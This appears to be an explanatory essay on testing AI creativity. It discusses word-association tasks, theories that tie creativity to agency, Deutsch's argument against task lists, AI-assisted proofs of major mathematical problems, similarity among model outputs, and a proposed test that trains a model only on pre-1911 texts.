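Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, some as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models generally did better on the word task, but with diminishing returns. The fitted curve peaks at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and then falls. The fall is weak evidence that the biggest models are less creative, because a curve of that shape has to turn down somewhere and the sizes of the commercial models are estimates by outsiders. The curve does suggest that increasing size alone will not make models as creative as the most creative people.

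### What distance between words leaves out

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found that no family of models, at any setting, scored higher on the word task than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary. They measured the distances between words with a different program from the usual one, partly because the usual one can give rare words inflated scores. Most models also did better when told to maximise their score than when given the ordinary instructions.

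Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues checked that models were following the instructions by also asking them for ten words of any kind, and every model scored lower on that request. This shows that the models were following the instruction to make the words different, but not that making them different is creative. The test can be a reasonable indicator of creativity in people because hardly anyone answers by picking words at random from a dictionary, and because scores correlate with other creative abilities. Neither reason automatically applies to machines, so the test's construct validity for them is doubtful. It measures whether a system can name largely unrelated things, but not whether the result is useful, which is half of the standard definition of creativity. Because it scores each list separately, it also can't detect when a model gives nearly the same list every time.

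Nakajima and colleagues address this by adding a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from one another, but each must also relate to the cue. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash offered "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven others. The program still measures the distance between the answers, but it also measures how close they are to the cue, so random words no longer score well. On this version, smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while the more advanced ones gave answers that were closer to the cue and differed less from one another. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes their answers more appropriate and less original. A list of ten related nouns is still far from a good poem or a useful invention, and they present their measure as a practical choice, not a full account of creativity.

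### Whether creating requires an agent

Some theorists would reject all of these tests because they think only an agent can create. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that nature is not truly creative, even when it produces shells that are beautiful, varied and sometimes surprising, since no agent is behind the process. The factory robot's lucky mistake is a similar case. If neither mechanism nor luck is enough, a creative product must come from someone who was trying to make it, or at least saw what was good about it.

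Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish the "functionalist" creativity of products from "ontological" creativity, which depends on how and by whom a thing was made. They think AI agents have come closer to ontological creativity than language models alone, because an agent can judge its own drafts, discard the bad ones and respond to what others produce. But they find three things missing. Agents have no interest of their own in their tasks, which other people set. Their work in one session does not change the model. They also have no personality or intentions, which Franceschelli and Musolesi connect to a lack of consciousness.

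The psychologist Liane Gabora emphasizes how creating changes the creator. In *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, Gabora and Bach (2024) accept that AI is creative if the criteria are novelty and usefulness. They contrast these criteria with a tradition in India that judges creativity by how much people transform themselves through making things. For example, a novelist might finish a book about her father and find that she sees both him and herself differently.

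This kind of change requires a self, which Gabora and Bach define as a bounded system that organises and preserves itself. A person has one at the level of the body, which heals its wounds, and another at the level of her worldview. When something contradicts that worldview, she keeps thinking until she has repaired it. Current AI systems do neither kind of repair, so Gabora and Bach call them tools and extensions of ourselves. They argue that to have a self, an AI would need parts that interact to produce new parts, until together they form a whole that can maintain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues set a very similar condition for agency.

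These conditions describe creative lives better than they identify creative acts. An advertising writer with no interest in soap may write a brilliant slogan for it because a client is paying, and not be changed by the work. A bad poet may be changed deeply by writing bad poems. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that interest in a task tends to make people's work more creative, but something can help creativity without being part of what creativity is. An agent's sessions also leave a trace on it if its saved notes count as part of the agent.

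The argument from luck is stronger, but it supports a condition weaker than agency. The robot deserves no credit because it did not put the tyre there to make a better car, just as, on the standard theory of action, the nervous waiter did not drop his tray intentionally. The designers did the creative part by noticing what the mistake was good for. A system that generates a hundred designs, tests them and keeps the best does the robot's work and some of the designers' work too. Its success is not just luck, whether or not it counts as an agent, and having a mechanism counts against its creativity no more than it does against people's.

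Others reply that a product can be judged without considering its maker. A reader can tell that an anonymous poem is good, and an engineer can test a new valve without asking whether its inventor enjoyed the work. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept this for functionalist creativity, since novelty, value and surprise are properties of the product or its effect on an audience. People who want to know what AI can contribute to medicine or music will mostly care about this kind of creativity, and researchers could measure it with a battery of cognitive tests without first settling whether the system is an agent.

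Still, one product shows only part of what such a battery is meant to measure. Historians can check whether an idea is new to the world, but an evaluator has to know what its maker had already seen to judge whether it is new to the maker. A single good design might also be a fluke. To estimate an ability, an evaluator would need to ask the same system for many more designs and, if it is a language model, find out what text it had already processed.

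## Whether a high score could hide a lack of creativity

A system might score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, or beat 99% of people at all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, without ever having had an original idea. Whether this is possible depends on what the batteries test in place of creativity and how creativity is related to the abilities they test.

### What the batteries test instead

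Burnell and colleagues deliberately left creativity out. People usually expect creative work to be both new and good, but judgements of quality are subjective and differ between fields, especially when nothing like the work existed before. They add that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They prefer to test the processes behind creativity, such as cognitive flexibility, knowledge of the world and problem solving.

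Burnell and colleagues' full list of abilities covers more of creativity than this explanation suggests. It includes abductive reasoning, which is inferring the most likely explanation for some observations and involves coming up with new hypotheses, and "knowledge discovery", the ability to generate new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions. A good test of knowledge discovery would in effect be a test of scientific creativity. However, somebody would have to judge whether the new hypotheses were any good, the difficulty that led Burnell and colleagues to leave creativity out.

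In their discussion of creativity, they also say that cognitive flexibility includes producing a wide variety of distinct ideas, but the definition in their list mentions only switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. A tester who followed that definition could measure flexibility with a card-sorting game, without asking for any ideas.

Hendrycks and colleagues do ask for ideas, as part of long-term memory retrieval. Six of the battery's 100 points are for fluency, which is tested with six kinds of task. Three of these ask a system to list uses for something like a pencil, ways to say something such as that a person is irrational, or solutions to a problem such as getting a reluctant child to go to school. The other three are listing words with something in common, such as palindromes, naming objects in pictures, and sketching as many figures as possible. If each kind is worth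 one point, a system that could not produce a single idea in the first three could still score 97%. Fluency is also about how quickly and easily ideas come, so twenty dull uses for a pencil could score higher than three ingenious ones. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got four of the six points, although GPT-5's total score was more than twice GPT-4's.

### Three ways creativity could relate to the score

Creativity may just be the measured abilities working together. If so, a chemist who knows a great deal, reasons well, switches easily between approaches and notices her own mistakes has everything she needs to be creative, and an AI with a full score could not lack creativity.

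Creativity may instead be a separate ability that usually accompanies the others. A high score would then be good but imperfect evidence of creativity, and the strength of that evidence would depend on how closely the two are correlated. Suppose battery scores and creativity both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5. Someone at the 99th percentile on the battery would have about a 9% chance of being below average in creativity. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance would be about 32%.

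Finally, creativity may be a separate ability that a system can lack even when all its other abilities are high. This is the only case in which a system with no creativity at all could get top marks on a battery of tests.

To find out which is true, researchers would need to test many systems on creative work outside the battery, such as a large set of open-ended projects. If creativity is made up of the measured abilities, systems with the same cognitive profile should do equally good creative work, apart from luck and measurement error. If it is separate but correlated, some systems will do consistently better creative work than others with the same profile, but those with high scores will rarely do badly. If even one system with excellent scores repeatedly failed at creative work, despite good instructions and enough time, that would show that creativity can be absent despite high scores.

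Studies of people can't show whether an AI with a high score is also creative. Hou and colleagues found that abilities psychologists group together in people did not reliably correlate in language models, so even if creativity and intelligence are correlated in people, they might not be in AI.

### Deutsch's argument that no list of tasks can test for it

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *Creative blocks* (2012) that general intelligence consists of creativity. He believed a machine could be creative, since he holds that a computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) had made no progress towards this. He wrote that nobody was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been (reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, 2012).

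The part of his argument that bears on testing has four premises:

1. What distinguishes general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. Explanations do not follow from data. As the introduction to Deutsch's later essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) says, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in regarding theories as bold guesses that evidence can only test.
3. To set a program a task, someone must specify which outputs would count as success.
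4. An explanation that someone has already specified is not new.

Success at specified tasks can therefore never show general intelligence. Deutsch's example is a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together. If the customer gives the programmers a list of acceptable explanations and the program later prints one, the program did not create that explanation, because the customer had to create it to write the list.

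The third premise is weak because people can often specify how to check an answer without knowing the answer. Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians then knew exactly what a proof would have to establish, although none could have supplied one. A program can now check such a proof line by line. An explanation of dark matter can't be checked so mechanically, but physicists could still derive predictions from a new one and test them. The argument therefore rules out only tests with an answer key.

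Deutsch could reply that a proof can be correct without explaining anything, and that physicists who judge an explanation are using the ability being tested. Both points are true, but the physicists can still judge well. Deutsch's argument does succeed against much of the existing test batteries, because an examiner could write out the answers to most of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions beforehand. A battery also has to be quick and repeatable, while judging a new scientific theory may take years.

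A reader commenting on *Creative blocks* objected that creativity must be some kind of search, guided by experience of similar problems. The reader cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem gives the objection little support, because most of those problems have no pattern, unlike the problems people care about. The idea of guided search is more useful, because it describes fairly well how AI has recently solved mathematical problems that nobody else had been able to solve.

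### Proving, choosing and inventing

Famous unsolved mathematical problems come close to the kind of test that Deutsch thought impossible, since nobody could have put the answers in the training data. But a mathematical discovery involves choosing a question worth asking, sometimes inventing the concepts needed to answer it, and finding a proof. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's view that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it.

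The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop infinite speed, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of about 10,000 agents found a flow that does so, 88 hours after the first agents started. The company's staff chose the problem and asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also had another AI tool collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on.

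The general strategy came from people too. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's system relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as did a rival project by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had built flows out of infinitely many layers, each of them well behaved, that together reached infinite speed. But the prize problem required a smooth outside force, and the force needed to drive all the layers at once was not smooth. The AI systems completed their approach by finding a way to make it smooth, a remarkable achievement that specialists had not managed.

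The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of machine creativity. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. It is 17 million lines long, in a language that computers can check, and independent experts confirmed it the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said in March that he was fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked.

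Levent Alpöge's account of his work with Claude suggests a new connection. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces part of the letter in which Alpöge describes who did what. He had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding real setting. By his account, Claude then went much further than he had. He gives an example involving an older proof of a similar hypothesis in a simpler number system. That proof depends on counting how many times a function's zero at a point is repeated, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed using a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which would replace one repetition, and suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge has a professional interest in praising Claude, but he is also best placed to know what it contributed.

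Mathematicians do not yet know whether the proof contains new concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating says OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with. The new proof seemed to him, at first glance, to have completely different ingredients. James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of the new proof builds deep theory and how much uses existing techniques. If it uses only existing techniques, Tao's expectation was wrong, and the hypothesis was a poorer test of creativity than mathematicians had believed.

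Even a new connection would not satisfy Franceschelli and Musolesi, because in Boden's terms it would be a combination rather than a transformation. But very few people transform a field either, and if a battery that compares AI with ordinary adults required transformation, nearly all of the adults would fail.

These results make it hard to believe that the best AI systems have no creativity, unless finding an unexpected route to a proof does not count as creative. They give much less evidence about whether the systems can choose questions, because people had picked out both problems long before and, in the Navier–Stokes case, also decided which attempts to pursue. As Understanding AI points out, the ability behind these proofs also may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt.

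### When solving a problem stops being a sign of insight

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies are pursuing problem-solving, which is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights and methods, which other mathematicians would spend years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook.

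Famous problems had construct validity as tests of insight because people could not solve them any other way. A system that can try and check far more approaches than any person may be able to solve them with less insight. The Navier–Stokes proof is at least consistent with this. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said that the 166-page paper was correct but had taught them very little. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine.

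But an unreadable paper does not prove that the system lacked insight. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting, and Buckmaster admitted that his own hurried papers were not well written either. A fairer test would be to ask the system which step was crucial, why earlier attempts had failed there, and what else the method could prove. Experts could then check its answers against their own analysis of the proof.

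In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the standard of understanding has always shifted. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, and the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result about symmetry, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He says that if celebrated problems prove easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

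Nguyen's reply is a good defence of using AI's proofs, but it weakens the case for treating them as evidence of creativity, because if the problems never required exceptional ingenuity, solving them does not demonstrate it.

### Sameness, and ideas that fail in practice

AI looks less creative on work with no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 real requests of this kind and studied how much models' answers varied. In one experiment, they had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. Most of the answers described time as either a river or, less often, a weaver. Individual models also repeated themselves, even at settings meant to encourage variety. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same.

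A cognitive battery could easily miss that a model's answers are too similar to one another. Each metaphor might be as good as the average person's, so a marker would notice the problem only by comparing many answers. The similarity matters most when many people depend on the same few models. For example, a thousand scientists who ask for a promising hypothesis may all end up testing the same one.

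Similar answers may not mean that a model is unable to vary them. Many people would also compare time to a river if asked for one metaphor, and a model that gives the most likely answer by default may have others available. Instructions can help, and OpenAI told its groups of mathematical agents to explore a diversity of approaches. A tester should therefore ask for variety before concluding that a model cannot produce it. If the model then succeeds, it has the ability but tends not to use it. Burnell and colleagues call that tendency a propensity.

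Research ideas raise a different problem because people are bad at judging them on paper. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 researchers in language technology write or review ideas. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the researchers'. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the two sources. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the source. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

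Random assignment makes this a strong design, because the people carrying out the AI's ideas were not systematically less skilled or less keen. But the study covered only 43 projects in one field and used a model from 2024, so it is better evidence about how to test creativity than about what current systems can do. An idea can seem novel because it combines fashionable terms in an unusual way, and its flaws may appear only when somebody tries to make it work. If a battery tested "knowledge discovery" by having judges read hypotheses, a system whose ideas consistently failed in the laboratory could score highly.

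The mathematical results do not have this problem, since a proof either passes the check or fails. This may also be why AI has come further in mathematics than in fields where it takes months to recognise a good idea. Developers can train a model on the results of millions of checked proofs, but not of millions of 100-hour research projects.

### Hiding a discovery from the model

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that addresses several of these difficulties. Researchers would train a model only on texts from before 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

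The design gets around Deutsch's argument. The examiners know the right explanation and can write it down in advance, but it is new to the model because nobody had thought of it when the model's texts were written. In Boden's terms, the idea would be new to its maker but not to history. The test also covers inventing concepts, which proving an existing conjecture may not require. Einstein, for example, had to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time, which no one had posed as a problem to solve.

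The test would be hard to run. A later preface, a footnote or a wrongly dated scan could reveal the answer. The question could reveal it too. For example, "Could gravity be a matter of geometry?" already contains the most important idea. A fair prompt would describe only what puzzled physicists at the time, such as the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, preferably without indicating which puzzles mattered.

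The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of writing down the right theory each time it tries. In 1,000 attempts, its chance of doing so at least once is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If the examiners then search all 1,000 theories for Einstein's, they are doing the selection, which is a large part of the creative work. The model should have to choose its best theory and defend it before anyone compares it with Einstein's.

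The shortage of old text is a more basic obstacle. Ranke-4B, a family of small models from researchers at the universities of Zurich and Cologne, includes one trained only on texts up to 1913. It learned from about 80 billion tokens, whereas leading models train on many trillions, and the researchers intended it for studying the past, not for testing discovery. Nobody appears to have run Hassabis's test on a model nearly as capable as today's best systems. A small model might fail simply because it could not follow the physics of 1911.

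Even a strong model's failure to discover general relativity would be hard to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover it. A more informative version of the test would use hundreds of discoveries of varying difficulty, most of them modest, and estimate how often the model makes each one. Researchers could also give the model ordinary tests of reasoning and knowledge, limited to what people knew at the time. If it did well on these tests but made hardly any of the discoveries, even easy ones that several people had made independently, that would be good evidence that a high score can hide a lack of creativity.
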